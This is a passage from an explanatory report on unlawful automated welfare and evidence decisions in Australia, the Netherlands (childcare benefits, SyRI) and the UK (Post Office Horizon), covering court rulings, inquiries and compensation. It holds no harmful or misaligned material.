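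A much larger group may have had their payments wrongly cancelled after a suspension. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says in *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* that an IT fault generally applied these cancellations too early between December 2020 and December 2025. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that roughly 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the department is inviting only the people it thinks most likely to qualify. It has also relaxed its evidence requirements, and a written statement will usually be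 enough to claim the lost benefit itself.

The department resumed these cancellations on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work. It expects the remaining penalties, including cancellation for a third failure in the Penalty Zone, to return in early 2027. Duggan, the head of the department, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that these remaining penalties will stay on hold until the necessary safeguards are in place, and that the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. The Point (2026) reported that the government has set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers.

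Welfare groups opposed the restart in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They pointed out that automated suspensions had continued throughout the reviews, and objected that the department was bringing cancellations back before it had made the Digital Protections Framework.

### Income apportionment: a ruling, an appeal and a retrospective law

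While the employment department was failing to apply a more lenient law, the Department of Social Services was dealing with the consequences of another unlawful practice, called income apportionment. Until December 2020, social security law counted a person's income in the fortnight in which they "first earned, derived or received" it. Payslips often covered different dates from the benefit fortnight, and many did not show which days a person had worked, so Centrelink spread the pay evenly over the period on the payslip.

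For example, a payslip might show A$700 for two weeks, with one week in each of two benefit fortnights. Centrelink would count A$350 in each fortnight, even if the person had worked only in the first week and the whole A$700 belonged in the first fortnight. Apportionment's errors tended to be smaller than Robodebt's because it started from an actual payslip and usually spread the money over weeks, not a whole year. In a worked example in the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* (2025), apportionment creates a debt of A$62.70 over two fortnights.

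The practice went back to at least 1991. It may have affected about 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion, held by around three million people, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025). Questions at a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal decisions in early 2021 alerted the agencies to the problem. The public did not learn from the Ombudsman that the practice was unlawful until August 2023.

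The department then needed a lawful way to recalculate the debts. It proposed counting pay in the fortnight when someone received it if the department did not know in which fortnight they had earned it. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2024) noted that some of the tribunal's first-tier decisions had accepted this reading and others had rejected it.

The test case concerned Matthew Chaplin, who worked at a grocery store while receiving a youth benefit in 2014–15. He mistakenly reported his after-tax pay instead of his pre-tax pay, and Centrelink said he owed A$911.98. On 28 August 2024, a three-member panel led by the tribunal's president rejected the department's interpretation in a decision that calls him FTXB to protect his identity. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced on 23 October that it would still review other people's debts using its own interpretation.

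As in Robodebt, a department was declining to apply a tribunal's reasoning to other people. But this time both the ruling and the disagreement were public. Chaplin himself appealed, with Victoria Legal Aid acting for him in the High Court, and the Department of Social Services (2025) said it had paused all affected debt activity until the Federal Court ruled.

The Federal Court accepted the department's reading by two judges to one in July 2025, and the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) upheld that result unanimously on 17 June 2026. If officials cannot establish when a person earned their pay, they must count it in the fortnight the person received it. The tribunal's error is a fair argument against requiring agencies to treat every tribunal ruling as final. But in October 2024 nobody knew how the courts would rule. If they had agreed with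 the tribunal, any debts calculated the department's way would have been unlawful too.

Parliament made the original practice lawful, which none of these rulings had done. An Act that received assent on 4 December 2025 provides that decisions about income between July 1991 and December 2020 are not invalid merely because they used apportionment, and it allows officials to use the method in new calculations for that period. The Act excludes Robodebt's averaging.

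The government argued that recalculating millions of old debts by hand would distress the people who owed them and divert billions of dollars from services. It said the debt had not changed significantly in the vast majority of cases it had recalculated. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* (2025) calls the practice "a genuine misinterpretation of the law" and gives the median affected debt as A$330.

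These are serious practical reasons, especially since the average debt was 19 years old. But most of the recalculations had lowered the debt, and in some cases the government owed the person money. Anglicare Australia, a charity, objected that the law denied people proper consideration of their cases. The Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did nothing about criminal prosecutions. The government had contacted 159 people whose prosecutions had been affected by apportionment, and in November 2023 two people with affected convictions were serving custodial sentences.

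In its own analysis of the bill, the department made the weaker argument that apportionment was reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". As with Robodebt, few people would have gone to court over so small a debt, so the lack of challenges is little evidence that the method was correct.

People with debts from 2003 to 2020 can apply until 29 January 2027 for a payment under a separate scheme. The scheme repays debts below A$200 in full but pays no more than A$600 for debts of A$5,000 or more, according to *Australian Government*, a notice from the Tasmanian welfare body TasCOSS.

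Carney had asked what would have stopped Robodebt if Parliament had authorised it. Apportionment provides a partial answer. Once the Act passed, people could no longer overturn an old debt just by showing that Centrelink had used a method that was unlawful at the time.

### Who may use a discretion

Parliament also considered the role of human judgement in two other areas in 2026. In aged care, where human assessors could not override the result of an assessment tool, a Senate bill proposed to let them. By contrast, a new disability insurance law allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", a phrase that suggests judgements as well as calculations.

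The job-seeker penalties are relevant to both the aged-care tool and the disability law. A power to override the aged-care tool would achieve little if the software gave assessors nowhere to record a different result, or if their managers assumed that nothing had changed. The disability law raises the opposite concern. The Ombudsman could call the job-seeker cancellations unlawful because the statute required a judgement that nobody had made. Where a statute lets a computer make the judgement, a person who thinks the result is wrong needs other grounds to challenge it.

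The courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. In its guidance, the Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore tells agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice. A general law could settle the question. The Attorney-General's Department has published a consultation paper on one, but the law is still a proposal.

In the meantime, the public cannot easily find out which agencies automate their decisions. The Information Commissioner found that only 4 of the 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed doing so. Some of the other 19 may never have used that authority.

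## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: courts that deferred to the tax authority

Dutch parents who went to court over their childcare allowance often lost, whereas people in Australia who took a Robodebt to the tribunal usually won, but the government ignored the rulings. For years the Netherlands' highest administrative court let the tax authority reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small error. The tax authority then cited the court's rulings as the reason it could not be more lenient.

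The allowance has covered part of parents' childcare costs since 2005. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the policy, and the tax authority pays the money in advance and corrects the amount later.

### How families came under suspicion

In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, promised more checks before payment. A computer system introduced in 2011 made such checks possible on a large scale.

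The tax authority used a risk-classification model to pick out suspicious applications. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a self-learning model that worked from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand, could ask parents for more documents, and decided what each parent owed.

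One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The data protection authority found that using this indicator was improper and discriminatory, and that the practice had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Its statement *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory* lists two further breaches. In May 2018 the tax authority still had some 1.4 million people recorded as dual nationals, although dual nationality had no bearing on the allowance. It also used applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud. According to NL Times, the tax authority had denied to the regulator in 2017 that it recorded second nationalities, although a childminder agency in Eindhoven had seen them in an official's spreadsheet the year before.

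A self-learning model can reproduce the habits of the officials whose decisions it learns from. If officials examine foreign parents' paperwork more strictly, they will find more errors in it, and the model may then treat foreign nationality as a sign of error. The regulator did not have to show that this had happened, because the tax authority did not need the data on nationality.

Many families also came under suspicion because of the childcare organisation they used. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue "facilitators", the people or organisations thought to be behind large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, officials stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, but had no figures to support this ratio.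 In 2015 they made a note to raise the effect on the innocent 20% with politicians, but the item eventually dropped off their list.

The best-known of these investigations, CAF 11, is named after the team's Dutch initials. The authorities concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the tax authority still pursued the parents who used it.

### How a small error became a large debt

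Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they had not paid their full share, or a signature was missing, the tax authority set their allowance for the year at zero and reclaimed the full amount, even though the parents had already spent it on childcare.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 90%. The parent receives €9,000 and should add €1,000, but pays only €600. A proportionate rule would give the parent 90% of the €9,600 spent on childcare.

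| | Proportionate rule | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the year | €8,640 | €0 |
| Amount to repay | €360 | €9,000 |
| Monthly payment over two years | €15 | €375 |

The error is the same in both columns, but the debt is 25 times as large under the tax authority's rule. Because poorer parents received larger allowances, they generally faced the largest debts.

People who could not afford such payments could ask for a personal repayment plan, which set the monthly amount according to their means and usually ended after two years. The tax authority refused these plans if it thought the debt was probably due to malice or gross negligence. Parents who were refused had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. If they fell behind, officials could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

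Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A random check later found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. Some of these cases counted as unjustified because officials had not properly recorded a reason or had never told the parents what it was, so some of the parents may still have made mistakes. But some officials seem to have thought little investigation necessary. An official memo of February 2016 proposed giving the label to everyone who owed more than €3,000, without verification, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal.

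Officials also had a financial reason to be strict. From 2013 the tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the same sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

Parents had trouble defending themselves. The tax authority asked them for additional evidence but would not tell them what was wrong or missing, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not meaningfully find out how the risk model worked either.

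### Parliament and the Council of State

The Dutch Council of State advises on bills, and one of its divisions is the highest court for many disputes between citizens and the government. In 2004 its advisory department recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the tax authority depart from the benefit rules in extreme cases. The government refused, arguing that the department paying millions of benefits had to operate like a machine. The House of Representatives considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

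The law did not require an all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero if a parent had paid no contribution. He considered this strict reading of the law only "arguable" and advised that the authority could instead award a lower amount and that officials should judge each case on its merits. The tax authority chose the strict reading and defended it in court to establish a precedent. The Council of State upheld it and later accepted full repayment for administrative errors too.

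These rulings affected ministers as well as parents. In late 2012, in a case involving the childcare organisation De Appelbloesem, Weekers wanted parents to pay only the contributions they had missed. That December the Council of State upheld a full recovery of benefits, and his officials told him he no longer had any other legal option. The tax authority had chosen the harsher of two possible readings of the law and asked the court to confirm it, and its officials now presented the ruling as a legal constraint.

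Parliament could have changed the law at any time. In 2014, officials at the tax authority proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution, and Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported them. The Ministry of Social Affairs did not favour a change, and Wiebes gave the matter no further thought. Because one ministry ran the scheme and another was responsible for its rules, each could regard the problem as the other's.

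By August 2017 the Council of State had condemned the way officials stopped payments in CAF 11. But it held that the all-or-nothing approach did not have to satisfy the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be no harsher than its purpose justifies. The judges may also have lacked relevant information. The inquiry found that officials had supplied incomplete information, including in court files, to achieve a particular legal or political result.

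The court abandoned its position on 23 October 2019. Parliament had not changed the relevant law since 2005, so the judges could have reached the same result years earlier. Two weeks before the ruling, two state secretaries had already decided to work out a proportionate rule, which took effect that December.

In a review of its own rulings published in November 2021, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long. That same month, the head of the data protection authority said the court was guilty of discrimination, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

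### The 2017 memo and what broke the deadlock

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the benefits department, wrote to its managers about CAF 11. She set out the tax authority's errors and advised it to compensate the parents. The managers decided to keep investigating each parent before making any offer. Palmen's advice did not reach Wiebes.

The National Ombudsman published his own report on CAF 11 in August. He found that the tax authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness, and he too recommended compensation. The following month a member of parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily. Wiebes replied that there was no evidence of this, an answer he later told the inquiry was "idiotic". His successor, Menno Snel, apologised only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the money, and left them to apply for damages themselves.

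Because both warnings concerned one group of parents, ministers could more easily treat CAF 11 as an isolated case. The tax authority also told officials at Social Affairs that nothing like it would happen again. Nobody in the government asked whether other investigations had used the same methods until people outside it forced them to.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, fought for the CAF 11 parents in court. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking the tax authority what it had based its suspicions on. Their questions led it to review its reasons for the CAF 11 investigation, and on 4 June 2019 Snel learned that the case against the parents was too weak. In late August the opposition Socialist Party presented a catalogue of other families' cases.

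Even then, Snel agreed to continue compulsory debt collection in similar investigations. The House of Representatives made him suspend it in early November. That month, an outside committee concluded that the tax authority had shown institutional bias in CAF 11. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 parents in that case had received compensation.

Palmen's memo took longer to emerge. Officials had suggested not filing it after a meeting in 2019, so that it would not turn up in response to parliamentary questions or freedom-of-information requests, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021). Senior officials did not object. The memo became public in October 2020 after questions from Pieter Omtzigt, a member of a governing party, but the government withheld its most important parts. The House received the whole document more than three and a half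 years after Palmen wrote it, and only after the legal advice had been read out at a public hearing of the inquiry.

### The inquiries and the fines

The 2020 inquiry concluded that the government, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. The inquiry had focused on what ministers and senior officials knew. Its instructions left out risk profiles, nationality and blacklists, and included the House's own role only where it had been prominent.

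A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy more broadly in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024). According to Van Baarle's *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (2024), the inquiry found that agencies had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment when they used data to fight fraud, and that some groups had come under suspicion more often than others. The inquiry also warned that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow, which a member of parliament raised with the government that October in Stultiens and Van Hijum's *Vragen van het lid Stultiens* (2024).

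Unlike the two inquiries, the data protection authority could impose penalties. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), it fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for unlawfully processing nationality data. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that broke privacy law in six ways, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Because the ministry pays with public money, the fines probably deterred it less than they would have deterred a company. The tax authority had already scrapped the risk model in 2020.

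A later investigation by the same regulator raised doubts about half of the tax authority's algorithms it examined, more than 50 in all. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, treats them as illegal. The tax authority calls that an exaggeration, because the regulator said only that it "questions" whether they comply with privacy law.

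Parliament also asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, why the checks had failed. In October 2021 the commission replied that the failings were "serious and systemic" and involved every branch of government (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021). But it called the Netherlands a well-functioning state whose rule-of-law mechanisms had worked in the end. NL Times reported that the commission recommended close scrutiny of AI used to select people for fraud checks and an annual report from the courts on laws that cause problems in practice. The commission also suggested re-examining the constitutional ban on judges reviewing Acts of Parliament against the Constitution.

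*Grinding the Orange Axe* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) calls the opinion evasive. The commission was right that lawyers, journalists and members of parliament eventually got the policy changed, but this took ten years from when the tax authority chose the strict reading, and some of the evidence came out only because individuals persisted. Constitutional review would not necessarily have helped much. The State Advocate had found room for a milder approach in the existing law, so the Council of State could have protected parents without overruling Parliament.

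### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. It finished their individual assessments in February 2026. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reports that each recognised parent receives at least €30,000 and that about 7,400 had objections pending that month. The average payment is more than €40,000.

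The number of true victims is less certain. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that at least 20,000 parents received compensation wrongly, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents did not qualify. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for true victims. The government will not ask for the money back.

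Parents can claim additional damages if, for example, they lost a home or a job. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 were waiting for an official damages committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

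One of the faster routes is also behind schedule. The foundation that runs it completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 for all eligible parents to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to ANP's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. At the current rate, it would complete about 4,500 cases in the 15 months from October 2026, rather than the roughly 10,100 needed. Sandra Palmen, who recommended compensation in 2017, is now the state secretary responsible for speeding this up.

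Courts are still deciding who else has a claim against the State. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable to three children whose mother had already received €197,092. The tax authority had reclaimed, withheld or set off more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it justifiably, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. It had also taken part of her wages, and she said she lost two homes because of the debts. The court held that the allowance rules protect parents, not children, but that the State should have considered the children's interests under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It called the family's situation exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling. On 3 December, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government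 about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### SyRI: a court that did not defer

On 5 February 2020, less than four months after the Council of State changed course, another court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of a separate fraud-detection system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system). The Ministry of Social Affairs ran SyRI for groups of agencies, including municipalities and the tax authority.

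The agencies supplied data from up to 17 categories, such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and an organisation working for the ministry replaced people's names with codes. Software then gave people points for each risk indicator they matched, such as claiming benefits as a single person while other records suggested that they lived with a partner. If someone's points reached a threshold, analysts at the ministry's inspectorate identified the person, looked for false matches and decided whether to issue a risk report. Agencies could use the report to start an investigation, and it could stay on file for two years without the person knowing.

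The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and that the inspectorate had validated the risk models. But the inspectorate also carried out the analysis, so it was validating its own work. The government would not disclose the models or indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court said in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not verify the government's account. Human checks for false matches did not solve the problem, because the final selection was also secret. Agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background.

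This court had several reasons not to defer as the Council of State had done. The claim relied on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and Dutch judges must apply binding treaty rights even though they cannot test an Act of Parliament against the Constitution. The court accepted that legislators deserved some latitude and that fighting fraud was a sufficiently pressing need, but it still fully reviewed whether the law struck a fair balance.

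Article 8 also made missing evidence count against the government, whereas in the allowance cases a missing document had counted against the parent. A government that interferes with private life has to justify doing so, and the secrecy around SyRI left the government unable to show that the system's safeguards were adequate.

Most of the successful claimants were campaign groups, which Dutch law allows to sue on behalf of the general public. Two writers also sued as private individuals, but the court rejected their claims because they could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Few people could have, since the government did not tell them when it had processed their data. The groups did not need to show such a link. They also challenged the legislation behind the whole system, so the judges had to consider how it treated everyone rather than whether one family had filled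 in its forms correctly.

The court set aside only the rules specific to SyRI, leaving in place the law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. It refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data. Although it could not verify how SyRI worked, it accepted the government's statement that the system was not using deep learning, a technique for finding complex patterns in data, at the time.

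The government did not appeal. A similar ruling against the tax authority's risk model might have removed the nationality indicator years earlier. But it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, so a parent selected for another reason could still have lost the whole year's allowance.

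## Horizon and AI-drafted police reports: computer records accepted as proof

English courts for years took the Post Office's word that its accounting system, Horizon, was reliable, whereas the Hague court refused to take the Dutch government's word for how SyRI worked. Horizon showed money missing from branches where nobody had stolen any. The British government owns the Post Office, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that prosecutors wrongly charged around 1,000 people because of Horizon. Some went to prison or lost everything they owned, and some killed themselves.

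In these prosecutions, only the detection of supposed losses was automated. Investigators and lawyers chose whom to charge, and juries and magistrates decided who was guilty. In England and Wales the Post Office usually brought the cases itself as private prosecutions, which any person or company can start. It was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and its evidence that Horizon worked came from Fujitsu, which had supplied the system. This is self-validation in all three of its forms, because the trial courts, the Post Office's overseers and its internal reviews all relied on the same assurance.

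### How a software fault looked like theft

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. It recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash the branch should have. The subpostmaster counted the cash, and if there was less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

Suppose a branch starts the day with £10,000, takes £3,000 from customers and pays out £2,000 in pensions. It should end the day with £11,000. If a fault makes Horizon record the £3,000 twice, the system will calculate a balance of £14,000 and show a shortfall of £3,000. It would show the same shortfall if it had recorded everything correctly and an employee had taken £3,000 from the till.

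Recounting the cash cannot distinguish the two cases, but the system's own records might, because they would contain the duplicate entry. Horizon's audit store was meant to hold every keystroke made in a branch. Fujitsu held this data, and the Post Office had to request it. Subpostmasters could not look at it themselves.

The Post Office treated shortfalls as debts that subpostmasters owed. Subpostmasters had to declare that their accounts balanced before they could start a new trading period. Some who could not find the missing money, or afford to replace it, signed off figures they knew were wrong. That was false accounting, so a software fault could lead an honest person to commit a crime. The Post Office sometimes dropped a theft charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting, and in those cases no court examined whether the money had ever been missing.

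### From section 69 to the presumption

English law once required some proof that a computer had worked. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

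Prosecutors disliked having to prove this even when nobody doubted the computer. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, consulted on the rule in 1995. The Post Office asked for it to be repealed without a replacement, as did the tax authority, British Telecom and the Crown Prosecution Service. The Commission recommended this in 1997, and Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000.

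The courts then reverted to an older common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument was in order unless there was evidence that it was not. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), when this presumption is applied to computers, the prosecution does not have to prove at the start that the system was reliable. If the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must then prove that it was.

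In principle, the defence only has to raise a doubt, not prove a fault, but the evidence for that doubt is usually inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a member of the House of Lords, notes that software contracts have long excluded any promise that a program will be free of errors. Courts nevertheless presumed that programs worked and put the burden of showing otherwise on people who had no access to them.

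### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over a post office in West Byfleet, south-west of London, in 2005. Horizon showed shortfalls from early on, and she put in money from her shop and her family to cover them. When auditors came in January 2008, she told them the accounts were short. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and stood trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

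The prosecution had no direct evidence that she had taken anything. Nobody had seen her do it, and investigators had not traced the money to her. The prosecution argued that Horizon showed a loss, that Horizon was reliable, and that she had lied about the accounts.

To raise a doubt about the second point, her lawyers needed to know what had gone wrong with Horizon elsewhere. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its support staff kept records of the faults that branches reported. The defence repeatedly asked for more information about the system and asked the court to stop the case because the Post Office had not supplied enough. The court refused. Misra's expert, the computer scientist Charles McLachlan, could therefore offer little more than hypotheses. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped to design Horizon, rejected them in his evidence for the prosecution.

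The judge asked the jurors to consider whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of branches. They convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

A few days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a note by Jenkins about a bug that made shortfalls disappear from the branch's screen while leaving the accounts wrong. They did not give it to the defence. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra used, so it did not cause her losses. But the note would have helped her lawyers challenge the claim that the system was sound and ask what other faults Fujitsu knew about. Notes of a meeting between the two companies that autumn include a warning that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

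After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. The defendant's conviction had depended on the belief that Horizon was reliable, and it then became a reason to hold that belief.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office did not give Clarke's advice to Misra, and her lawyers learned of it only in 2020, during her appeal.

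It is debatable how far the legal presumption itself caused such convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Misra's prosecutors called a witness to say that Horizon worked. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court.

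The presumption that a computer system works affects which side is disadvantaged when evidence is missing, although a new rule of evidence would not have made the Post Office honest. If the prosecution has to prove that the system works, an undisclosed error log leaves a gap in its own case. Under the presumption, Misra was disadvantaged because her lawyers could not point to a specific fault, even though the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records.

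### The judges change course

Subpostmasters had been comparing their experiences since at least 2009, when Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate, then dismissed them in 2015. Horizon was finally examined properly in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, in which Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led about 550 claimants. They obtained Fujitsu's error records after long resistance.

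The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It lost the first judgment, on the contracts, in March 2019, then tried and failed to have the judge, Peter Fraser, removed for apparent bias.

In December 2019, Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon used until 2010 had not been remotely robust. Its bugs had created false shortfalls many times. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Fraser likened the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The claimants had already settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the firm that financed the case.

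The civil judgment could not overturn convictions, which required separate appeals. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and upheld three because it found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. The court said the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in the accounts as an established loss.

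Appeals went slowly because each person had to bring their own case. Many did not want to face a court again, and some had died. By January 2024, when a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, the courts had overturned fewer than 100 of more than 900 convictions.

### Parliament overrules the courts

The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, so the people convicted did not have to appeal. It covers theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act.

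Some lawyers objected on constitutional grounds, because judges should decide whether a conviction is safe by looking at the evidence in each case, and Parliament had cleared hundreds of people by category. A future government might cite the Act to justify undoing verdicts it disliked. The Act also probably cleared some people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk and required applicants for compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence.

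The law also awkwardly excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, because Parliament wanted to avoid contradicting senior judges directly. Someone who had never appealed could therefore be cleared automatically, while someone with a similar case who had appealed and lost remained convicted.

The argument for the Act was that individual appeals had failed as a remedy. The defendants had good reason to distrust the courts, and much of the evidence needed to retry old cases fairly was gone. As in the Robodebt cases, rulings for individuals did not help the much larger group with the same problem, but here Parliament extended the remedy to almost everyone.

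Lloyd reports that by 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and that 87% of claims had been settled. Most of these people had lost money without being prosecuted.

### The inquiry and the lawyers

In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which covered the harm to victims and the compensation schemes. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office still kept up the fiction that the system's data was always accurate.

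Sir Wyn Williams has not yet published his findings on who was responsible. In July 2026 he said that five more volumes were some months from completion and that he would publish them together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The law requires him to warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies. By July he had sent warnings for two of the five volumes.

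Even a statutory inquiry has limited power over witnesses abroad. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer during the Bates litigation, lives in Australia and refused to give oral evidence, and Williams had no adequate means of compelling her. England's regulator of solicitors has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over that refusal.

The barristers' regulator has a similar problem because it cannot compel anyone to produce evidence, and an independent board that advises on Horizon compensation has warned that investigations could fail as a result, according to Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*. The solicitors' regulator can compel evidence, but the High Court ruled in September 2026 that this power does not extend to confidential communications between lawyers and clients. The ruling seriously restricts any investigation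 into what the Post Office's lawyers knew. The regulator has permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture, between 1992 and 2000, and consultants concluded in 2024 that it too was probably unreliable. The first appeal by someone convicted on Capture's figures was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026. The Post Office opposed it, although the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. In the House of Lords debate published as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was still arguing that the computer could not be wrong. In October the government announced an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

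### Reforming the presumption

The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for information technology, called the presumption "exceptionally difficult" to rebut because defendants struggle to get system logs and error reports, and some lower courts lack the expertise to assess them.

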